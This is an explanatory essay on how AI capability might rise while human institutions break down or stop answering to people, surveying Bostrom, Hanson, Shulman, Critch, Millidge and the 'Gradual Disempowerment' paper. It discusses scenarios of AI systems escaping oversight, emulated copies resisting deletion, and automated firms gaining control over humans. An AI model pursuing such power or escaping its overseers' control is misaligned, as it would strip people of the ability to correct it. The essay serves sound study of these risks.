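# Advanced AI and the collapse of human institutions: how both could happen at once

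## What does it mean for AI to advance while human institutions collapse?

Some writing about the future describes artificial intelligence (AI) systems becoming more capable and more numerous while the courts, governments, labour markets and universities that people rely on stop working, or keep working but no longer serve people. Most forecasts about advanced technology instead describe science and society advancing together, or society collapsing and science collapsing with it. The smaller literature on AI advancing while institutions fail contains more arguments and scenarios than data, because nothing like this has yet happened on a large scale.

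### Two outcomes that writers usually keep apart

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) divides humanity's possible long-run futures into four groups. In extinction, the human species dies out. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly collapses and people rebuild it. In plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present state. In posthumanity, technology or the economy develops so far that the human condition itself changes; either a population above one trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years would qualify. Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could last, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill off the species, and given enough time some cycle would lead to posthumanity or extinction.

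The paper's charts help explain why collapse and posthumanity are separate outcomes in this scheme. Each future is a single line showing the level of development over time. The line turns down in a collapse and rises above the human range in posthumanity, and it cannot do both at once. Bostrom also uses the word "technology" very broadly, to include institutions such as double-entry bookkeeping and the rules for running a meeting as well as machines, so better computers and better courts both raise the line. Showing AI progress together with social collapse requires a rising line for what AI can do and a separate, falling line for how well human institutions work.

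One passage in the paper comes close to allowing that AI could advance while institutions collapse. Joseph Tainter, who studies past collapses, holds that societies solve their supply problems by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure and armies, until each addition costs more than it brings in. One could argue that a similar limit on social complexity will stop technology short of the posthuman level. Bostrom answers that posthuman technology may not require a much more complex society than the present one. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that AI development could continue with *less* working social organisation than exists today, as it would have to during a collapse.

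Earlier writers had loosely linked advancing AI to the collapse of institutions. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and called what would follow the "Post-Human era". He also repeated a quip by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with such tools might decide they no longer need citizens. The philosopher Nick Land was blunter in "Meltdown", an essay that Epoch Magazine dates to 1994. Spike Art Magazine quotes its claim that technological and economic acceleration "crumbles social order in auto-sophisticating machine runaway", and presents it as an accurate description of the present. The claim is an excellent slogan for the subject, but it doesn't describe a mechanism that anyone could check.

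### Institutions, posthuman agents and uploads

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people cooperate, such as a court, a tax system, a market or a university. A court continues as its judges come and go, but it can also fail while all of them are still in office.

A posthuman agent is a mind that is descended from humans or made by them and has abilities far beyond theirs. It could be an AI, an upload or an altered human. The term is narrower than the "posthuman condition" in Bostrom's paper, which describes a whole society and could in principle arrive without any new kind of mind.

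An upload, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", is a hypothetical computer emulation of a particular human brain. Bostrom describes how someone might make one. A machine would slice preserved brain tissue and scan it under an array of microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scans and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would run the result, and if the procedure worked, the original person's memory and personality would exist as software. The engineers would need less neuroscience if they had a better scanner and computer.

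Uploads matter to institutions because they could be copied. Raising and training a human worker takes two decades, but copying an upload would take minutes or hours, and each copy would have all the original's skills. Only the supply of computing hardware would limit the number of copies. Elections and wage bargaining both rest on the assumption that the number of people changes slowly. AI programs can already be copied this way, so the problem does not depend on anyone ever scanning a brain.

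### Two forms of collapse

"Collapse" can refer to two different kinds of institutional failure. The first is breakdown, in which an institution stops doing its job. A county court, for example, might become unable to hear cases because filings arrive faster than the clerks can log them. Hearing dates slip from months to years, and people with good claims stop bothering to sue. The second is loss of responsiveness, in which an institution still functions but no longer answers to the people it governs. The same court might hear every case within a week and issue clear rulings, yet ignore the public's interests because the votes, payments and protests of the people under its judgments don't matter to whoever runs it.

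An institution's loss of responsiveness is more likely to go unnoticed than its breakdown. Anyone waiting for a hearing date can see that a court has broken down, but a court that has stopped answering to the public may be reporting the best statistics in its history. Bostrom describes this with the phrase "creeping normalcy", borrowed from Jared Diamond, another writer on past collapses. A slow trend is hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs, so people accept in small steps a change they would have fought had it come all at once.

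The distinction between breakdown and loss of responsiveness matters for both evidence and remedies. A backlog of cases doesn't show whose interests a court serves. A government could clear the backlog by automating the court, but if the automation removed the officials to whom the public used to appeal, fixing the breakdown would make the court less responsive.

There is no agreed threshold for when failing institutions amount to a collapse. One bad court is a local problem. The term "collapse" begins to fit when so many institutions fail together that people can no longer get around a failing institution by turning to another.

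### What the combination leaves out

Human extinction is a separate subject, because people survive in the scenario discussed here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other extreme endpoints. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it, though they may live in material comfort. Breakdown would lead towards irreversible collapse if it went far enough and nobody could repair it, while loss of responsiveness would lead towards permanent disempowerment. Both are weaker conditions than the endpoints, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that severe disruption does not prove a permanent outcome. Whether the outcome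 is permanent depends on whether people keep the means to rebuild.

The combination also does not require a deliberate AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes power according to a plan. Institutions can fail without anyone planning it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intent, since badly specified goals, human misuse and unsafe incentives inside organisations can all produce it. The best-known account without a seizure of power is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. A takeover might well follow a collapse, since a weak state is easier to displace, but it is a separate event and needs its own argument.

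A collapse could also be broad enough to end AI development. If power grids and chip factories stop, data centres stop soon after. The table compares this case with the other combinations.

| | Human institutions working | Human institutions failing |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability rising | Society absorbs AI, as in hopeful accounts of posthumanity | AI advances while people lose institutions that work or that answer to them |
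| AI capability falling or halted | A deliberate halt, or a technological plateau | General collapse, in which AI goes down with the society that built it |

Extinction has no place in the table, since it leaves no human institutions to work or to fail.

The top right-hand cell looks unstable at first sight, because an AI company is itself an institution and depends on electricity, chip suppliers, enforceable contracts and staff who turn up. For AI to keep advancing, either enough human institutions must survive to support its development, or AI must become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their machinery could maintain and copy themselves without human help. Loss of responsiveness fits this cell far more easily than breakdown. A state could keep the grid running and enforce contracts for AI firms while ignoring its citizens, and AI progress would not suffer. Widespread breakdowns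 would have to leave the power stations working.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer some notation that helps to show what is unusual about this cell. They write the gap between AI's capability and society's control of it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, other institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. Most worry about AI concerns the case where both terms grow and C_AI grows faster. When the institutions that exercise control are themselves failing, C_control shrinks, and the gap would widen even if AI stood still.

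The notation is shorthand, and conclusions should not depend heavily on it. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap may still leave a safe margin. The notation also covers only society's control over AI. A pension office that stops paying pensions has failed as an institution, but its failure may not change C_control.

### AI in December 2026

AI is advancing quickly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in testing before release the company's newest model designed three working electronic devices, settled two unsolved questions about black holes, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which the model started from an empty folder, directed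 more than 1,000 AI subagents for eight days, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. AI also speeds up its own development. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly 3. Both companies sell their new models widely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as a model for everyday work, and individual subscribers, businesses and universities can use both Sol and Astra, while Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in every paid plan. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested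 six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability. Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, a test that leaves out physical work and dealings with other people.

At least one check on AI worked in the autumn of 2026. Rojas reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. This was a single company enforcing its own standards, which it could also rewrite, but the decision is a small piece of evidence that an institution can still stop a release.

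### Before, because of, or after

Writers who expect AI progress and institutional failure to coincide disagree about which comes first, and the order changes what would count as evidence.

Institutions might fail before the most capable AI exists. Debt, war or public distrust could cause the failure, perhaps with weaker AI contributing, while AI development continues in a firm or country that escaped it. Bostrom observes that every collapse in history has been local, in that other societies carried on from where the fallen one had left off. But if the failure hits the places that make the chips and house the data centres, AI capability stalls, as in the bottom row of the table.

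Alternatively, AI might cause institutions to fail by giving them more work than they can handle, removing the wages and taxes that fund them, or making the people inside them unnecessary. The AI would not need to be very capable. A model that falls short of Epoch's standard for employees could still draft ten thousand complaints to a planning office overnight. This explanation is the easiest to test, because the damage should show up in caseloads, payrolls and tax receipts as AI spreads. If those figures held steady for years despite that spread, that would be evidence against it.

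In the remaining case, institutions fail after people have come to depend on AI. For example, a tax authority might hand its assessments to an AI system, let its inspectors go, and a decade later have nobody who could do the work by hand. The authority would then break down if the system failed, or stop responding to the public if the system kept running on terms the public could not change. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar path to permanent disempowerment, in which consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency wears away, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They add that delegation alone does not prove disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and bodies with the power to revise the arrangement. But nobody learns whether those protections work until someone tries to use them.

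A single country could go through more than one of these cases. A government short of money might adopt AI because it is cheap, lay off staff it can no longer pay, and come to depend on AI within a few years. But evidence about one case does not apply well to another. The history of failed states is a good guide to institutions that collapse early, but it is much less useful for understanding dependence, because those states had not handed their courts or treasuries to machines.

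## What happens if posthuman minds and automated firms compete without restraint?

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* treats progress and collapse as alternatives, but his older paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), combines them. It describes a world in which minds keep getting more complex and productive while competition removes everything that people value in them. The minds and organisations that multiply fastest end up with almost all the resources, without any disaster or any machine turning hostile. Other writers have since applied similar reasoning to companies run by AI, without assuming uploaded human minds.

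### Bostrom's two scenarios

In one scenario, uploaded minds copy themselves, and engineers learn to isolate single mental abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and plug one upload's module into another upload's mind. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so the standard spreads. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient and fall behind. Eventually, the economy may consist of modules and vast colonies of modules, none of them conscious.

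Bostrom objects that these machines would feel nothing, so nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, though he does not object to machines replacing biological humans. In his later book *Superintelligence*, he calls such a society "a Disneyland with no children". The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this passage in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014).

In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have almost nothing to enjoy. People like jokes, sport, music and company because those tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. The same tastes may not help minds compete in an economy where minds can be copied. The most competitive mind there might be one that does dull, repetitive work without a break, all to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

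### The argument, premise by premise

Both scenarios rest on the same five premises.

1. Human desires do not maximise reproduction. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium: old dispositions persist because selection has not had time to remove them.
2. Copying would end the delay, because a population of uploads or AIs could double in days.
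3. Population would outrun wealth. Average income has risen for two centuries only because the economy grew faster than the number of people. If minds could copy themselves freely, income would fall until they could barely afford to exist, as the economist Thomas Malthus once expected of human workers. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Expanding into space at the speed of light would not help for long, because the resources within reach would grow roughly with the square of time while the population grew exponentially.
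4. Some of what people value costs output. When income is close to subsistence, a mind that spends on play can pay for fewer copies than one that does not.
5. Nobody with enough power intervenes.

If all five hold, eudaemonic agents, Bostrom's term for minds that keep leisure, play and perhaps consciousness, lose the competition. They might die out, or survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He counts both as disasters, because even in the milder case the rest of the universe's resources go to waste.

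Bostrom sees no strong reason either to expect this outcome by default or to rule it out. He is arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution leads upwards. He also considers an obvious objection to the fourth premise: dancing and poetry may survive as hard-to-fake signals of ability, like a peacock's tail. He answers that much display serves sexual selection, which uploads would not need, and that an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on such signals. Some displays also have no value in themselves. These points are reasonable, but they show only that valued traits *might* be a competitive disadvantage.

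### How far a small advantage goes

The following example is illustrative, and its growth rates are invented. Two populations of uploads start at equal size. One grows by 10% per generation. The other grows by 9%, because its members spend a little of their income on things other than copying. After n generations the ratio between them is

(1.10 / 1.09)^n

After 500 generations, the faster-growing population is about 96 times as large as the slower one and makes up 99% of the total. With human generations of 25 years, that would take 12,500 years, which is too far ahead for anyone to plan for. If uploaded minds copy themselves monthly, it takes about 42 years, which is within one human career.

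Hardware would run out long before even the slower population multiplied by about five billion billion, as it does in the example. But the ratio between the two groups would keep changing even if hardware capped their total population, as long as the faster group kept its relative advantage. The example also assumes that the slower group never learns the faster group's methods and that nobody ever limits copying.

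### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom thinks any attempt to stop ruthless minds from arising would fail. Error-correcting codes can prevent copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn and exchange modules, and some people alive today would gladly copy themselves without limit if they could. A better policy would change which minds prosper. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, while leaving useful and harmless machines alone.

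Markets alone would not ensure that eudaemonic agents survive. Powerful competitors might steal from them or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and the eudaemonic agents' values might drift. Their survival is also a public good, so a million people could all want it and each leave the others to pay for it.

A single country would not succeed either. Rivals that did not tax their most productive minds would outgrow it, and selection would start again among countries. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy, because it would have no competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of states, or a moral code that enforces itself.

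A singleton's lack of competitors also makes it a dangerous remedy. If it became oppressive, no outside power could defeat it and people would have nowhere to flee. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now. Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, accepts most of the diagnosis but expects every attempt at a singleton to fail. The timing is also awkward, because people would have to build the most powerful institution in history just as they were losing control of ordinary ones.

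### Shulman's superorganisms

Competition might reward teamwork more than selfishness. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism.

A superorganism gains its advantage by deleting copies of its members. Suppose an emulated accountant is sharpest at ten in the morning. The superorganism saves her in that state, starts a fresh copy for each short task, and erases the copy afterwards, so the accountant at work is never tired or bored. A self-interested emulation would try to escape deletion. Shulman thinks this method could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the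 best, and delete the rest, which would let its lead grow over time.

In an open market, owners would keep making copies until wages barely covered the rent on a computer. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. A state could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a state that allowed them would soon dominate. Shulman also considers two powers that could each destroy the other with a surprise attack, but where retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested citizens would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built more hardware.

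The same loyalty would make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted mind and replace each copy before its views drifted. Hostile states could admit joint teams of inspectors and reset them regularly so that they carried no secrets home. Shulman notes that these techniques could protect either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. His paper weakens Bostrom's premise that nobody will coordinate, but it also makes the danger of Bostrom's remedy more vivid.

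### Who works and who owns in Hanson's world

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an upload economy in much more detail and views it much more favorably. He assumes cheap brain emulations ("ems") and lightly regulated markets, then applies standard economics. Once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and engineers have found a similar number of useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. "Spurs", copies that exist for a single working day or less, do most of the work. The economy doubles every few weeks. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says the era may last only a year or two before something else follows, "I know not what".

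Ordinary humans do none of this work. They cannot earn wages, so they live on what they own. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth rises fast. Ems crowd into a few dense cities, which leaves humans most of the Earth, at least for a while. Hanson calls humans "collectively" rich, but a person with no savings may not share in that wealth, and he advises making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance. Institutions in this world often work better than they do today, but they work for ems. For humans, this is almost entirely a loss of responsiveness rather than a breakdown.

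Several critics doubt that Hanson's world would be so pleasant. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), notes that Hanson predicts em behaviour from typical human behaviour but also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan argues that employers would surely pick humble workaholics with little personal life, which would bring Hanson's world much closer to Bostrom's scenario of endless work. Hanson does not expect copies to resist being ended, but the reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* does.

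Scott Alexander and Hanson disagree about how far anyone could edit a mind. In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander argues that harsh competition among editable minds would remove love, art and hobbies. Hanson assumes that brains are too poorly understood for more than limited tweaks, so ems would keep their human capacities, though perhaps with less inclination towards art, sex or parenting. His assumption is sensible for ems but doesn't carry over to AI systems, which developers retrain and redesign all the time. He also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but AI is already well past halfway and there are no ems.

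### Automated companies in place of uploads

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines technology firms selling a "management assistant" that lets managers automate most of their own jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another, and robots and software replace nearly all their human staff, who retire on generous terms. Critch calls the resulting network the production web. Human-run banks are too slow for its firms, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot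 shut them down.

In another version, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract production-web firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Critch varies the details to show that the outcome does not depend on who takes which step. If one firm slows down for safety, a competitor takes its customers. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and concludes that fixing or closing a single company would not stop it. Stopping it would require reducing the competitive pressure on all companies.

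Critch's stories end in human extinction, as the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Competition alone would not lead to that ending, because an AI that faithfully served its firm's shareholders would hardly destroy the air they breathe. Critch also stipulates that the firms' real objectives are opaque products of training, which amounts to assuming that alignment has partly failed. The earlier part of the stories is easier to believe. A company board might stop reviewing its AI's decisions because the reviews lose it deals, even though every board would prefer that all of them kept reviewing.

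Scott Alexander describes a different path to a similar world in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. An automated fund buys its shares. Eventually the company has no human customers, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step is profitable, but the resulting economy grows without serving anybody. In the simplest version, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade forever.

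Alexander raises objections to his own idea. The first companies must sell to humans, later ones must sell to those companies, and humans seem to be the shareholders at the end of every chain of ownership, so a closed loop would have to form by accident. He thinks it might, if a hundred layers of firms separated a mine from any human customer and each layer slightly misjudged what the next one needed. As an invented example, if each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, only 37% would be left after a hundred layers. He also expects superintelligence to arrive before such an economy has time to develop.

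The economist Robert Murphy answered him within weeks in Consulting by RPM's *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016). He argued that the steel loop needs iron ore, so if humans own the mines, the robots cannot multiply without human approval. Murphy is right as long as humans keep owning the mines and somebody enforces their property rights.

### Would property law protect humans?

Hanson thinks the new agents would enforce the law for their own sake. He first made the argument in 1994 and returned to it in Overcoming Bias' *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might fear they were next. Robbing a group takes coordination, which is difficult and risky for whoever proposes it. One successful robbery makes the next easier to organise, so agents who could profit from the first have reason to fear the second. He thinks this is partly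 why nobody robs today's pensioners, even though they are weak and often own a good deal. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares the future to a foreign country where one has to retire, and where the locals' tastes hardly matter as long as they obey the law and apply it equally to foreigners.

The argument holds only if humans stay well integrated with AIs in business and daily life and AIs gain power gradually. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines how much of the protection would survive if the powerful agents had no compassion. Fear of punishment for breaking ranks and fear of setting a precedent should still restrain them. Both fears weaken if there is an obvious line between humans and AIs, because each AI could then expect the others to take its side, and robbing humans would look like a special case that threatened nobody else. The essay recommends a wide variety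 of robots and human-robot mixtures to blur the line, and it warns against separate legal systems. It also concedes that majorities have often taken the property of minorities they hated.

Under current law an AI cannot own anything, which is the line the essay warns about. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that this traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, no matter what the other does. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. Guive adds in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would have something to lose by rebelling.

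But AIs that own property can also accumulate it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues that humans would lose control even with peace and secure ownership. His historical example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and ran most governments when the Industrial Revolution began, but had become a minor force within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways rather than land, and much of it went to newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners could not charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because only the industrialist knew what a factory there would earn.

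Millidge argues that AI agents would gain a foothold in the same way and that small losses would compound. If humans lose 1% of their share of wealth in each round of growth, they hold half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Millidge suspects that incumbents usually keep less than half of new value. If the human share halved every round, it would be below 1% after seven. These figures probably overstate the speed of the decline, because they assume that humans recover nothing through taxes or by buying stock in AI firms. Human wealth could also grow while the human share shrank. If the economy doubled each round and humans lost 1% of their share, their wealth would still grow by 98%.

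Hanson and Millidge both expect humans to become richer while owning a smaller fraction of everything. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property could keep many descendants alive among far richer neighbours, and he is content with that. Millidge cares about who makes the decisions. He thinks human owners would keep receiving dividends but would lose control well before they lost their majority stake, because investors already struggle to direct managers, and these managers would be faster and cleverer than the investors. His remedy is to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently, which is close to the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein propose.

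The aristocracy is an imperfect precedent. A commenter on the forum version of Millidge's essay objects that aristocrats were never a single class with one interest, and adds that a peaceful handover is less troubling if AIs deserve the future as children do. Whether successors could make up for what humans lose is a separate question. In one respect, humans would be worse off than aristocrats, whose grandsons could become engineers and join the winning side.

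Averages also don't show who owns the capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects wealth under full automation to keep compounding for those who already have it, and warns of extreme inequality without a global, highly progressive tax on capital. He points out that the sultan of Oman can invest in a private AI company, while an American with an ordinary retirement account cannot. Property law protects what people already own, so it would do little for a family that had lived on wages.

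### Which premises matter most

The weakest premise is that human traits are a competitive disadvantage. Shulman challenged it on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), by imagining two civilisations competing to settle the stars: the "Locusts", who want only to expand, and the "Eudaimonians", who want good lives. He argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast because they can also put colonisation first. In the example above, that would mean growing at 9.99% instead of 9%. After 500 generations, the faster population would be only 5% larger, rather than 96 times larger. His argument works for patient minds whose values stay fixed. It applies less well to Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, where consciousness or an undivided personality might itself slow the work down, though nobody knows whether it would.

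There is better evidence for strong selection, at least in biology. Sotala describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave viral RNA all the raw materials it needed and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. Within 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, losing everything that did not help it copy. The experiment shows how quickly selection can discard what has become useless, but not which human traits would be useless to an upload or an AI. People also decide which AI models to train and pay for, so selection would favour whatever those people want until AIs controlled their own copying.

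Bostrom's scenario of a world without conscious or happy minds depends on both premises and a failure of coordination. Humans could lose control under fewer conditions. Biological humans cannot copy themselves, so their share would shrink even if every AI could enjoy things like music, provided that AIs could own and reinvest wealth or that automated firms escaped their owners' supervision. For humans to be violently dispossessed, the law would also have to break down.

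The one premise on which all the stories depend, including the production web, is about coordination. People can test it without a singleton. An agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips and host most data centres could slow copying for a while, but by Bostrom's reasoning it would have to hold for as long as countries could gain by defecting.

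## Why might institutions stop serving people when AI does the work?

Governments, companies and broadcasters have needed people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and audiences, so they have mostly had to treat them tolerably. If AI filled those roles, institutions could keep functioning but stop responding to people's needs.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a version that July. The word "gradual" may mislead, since Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process might take only a few years, which is slow only compared with a sudden takeover.

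### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and other large systems give people roughly what they want. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers normally apply to a single AI system. They don't mean that society is fair, and they stress that nothing guarantees this alignment. Similar systems have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocides.

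The second claim is that people have kept institutions serving them in two ways. They steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions need their labour and judgement. For example, a government that lets its soldiers go hungry soon loses its army. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

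The other four claims describe what happens as AI replaces people, even if every AI does what it is told. Both kinds of influence weaken. A dock strike, for example, achieves little if the cranes run themselves. AI also follows existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A lender that profits from confusing fees could have software design the most confusing fee for each customer. Trouble in one system spreads to the next, because money buys political influence and political influence brings in more money. If enough systems drift away from human interests at the same time, people can no longer control resources or affect what happens to them, and in the worst case they cannot get food and shelter.

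The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which needs a qualification. Slave plantations depended completely on the people who worked them and treated those people monstrously. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the argument overall, notes that many dictatorships have served their people terribly while relying on them. He emphasizes people's ability to withhold work or rebel more, and he expects AI to take that away too.

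### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and roughly 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues read these figures as a sign that the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages to spend. If AI grew, shipped and served the coffee, the customer would need some other source of money.

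Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. AI could do that work too. It also has a cost advantage unrelated to skill, because employers pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for people but not for software. Expecting AI to replace people can do damage before the technology is ready. A student who believes that AI will soon read X-rays better than any doctor has little reason to spend ten years becoming a radiologist, and a hospital has little reason to train her. A few years later, the hospital is short of radiologists and has to buy the AI.

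Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe result. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or a basic income, but AI systems make most economic decisions and most investment goes into things that AI systems use. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might then cost almost nothing while food became unaffordable.

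David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described how the first could turn into the second in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land. After many doublings of the machine economy, the same acre could support millions of virtual minds, and the family's way of life starts to look criminally wasteful. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period before that, and he admits he has no decisive argument against the possibility that humans could collect a small rent forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's essay on the landed aristocracy to argue that ownership alone would not protect humans.

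### The state

States depend on people for money, force and daily administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to be more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that needed willing soldiers had reason to extend political rights. Duvenaud believes that this kind of competition, more than moral progress, produced liberal democracy. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the 80,000 Hours podcast.

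Suppose a government is deciding whether to keep a college that trains nurses. Today, the graduates will pay taxes, and ministers would face bad headlines if hospitals ran out of staff. If machines did the nursing, the college would bring in nothing, and closing it would save money, so the government could have reason to close it even if nobody there disliked nurses.

Governments also depend on people to use force. Even a dictator needs police officers who will fire on a crowd, and officers with relatives in it may refuse, or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. Autonomous weapons would remove this reason to refuse, and a regime could use automated surveillance to find the organisers before a crowd forms. In administration and the courts, officials now use discretion when a rule produces an absurd result. AI systems that draft, interpret and apply the rules might be more consistent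 and less corrupt, but they could also make the law too complicated for anyone to challenge without another AI.

Elections could still continue. Duvenaud expects voters to keep choosing politicians who promise to protect human jobs, but he expects those politicians to find that they can't slow automation without falling behind rival states. He also predicts that governments will restrict protest. If 30% or 40% of people have no job, they can block roads every day, and he thinks a state that tolerated this would collapse. Wiblin remarked that people would then lose their political power because they had become so good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed. This may be the least secure part of his account, because a government facing that many angry voters might instead give them what they want, as governments have often done.

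### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs, art and media, and they describe it as a process of evolution in which ideas compete for human hosts. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ideas can spread too, but a creed that ruins its community tends to disappear with it, which has limited how much damage a creed can do.

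AI can write stories, recommend them and keep lonely people company. As AI systems also start to read and respond to one another's output, an idea could spread because machines copy it easily, whether or not it helps anybody. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was small, and people did much to spread Sydney because they found it fascinating. The case therefore shows how a pattern can become established in AI systems, but not that culture can thrive without a human audience.

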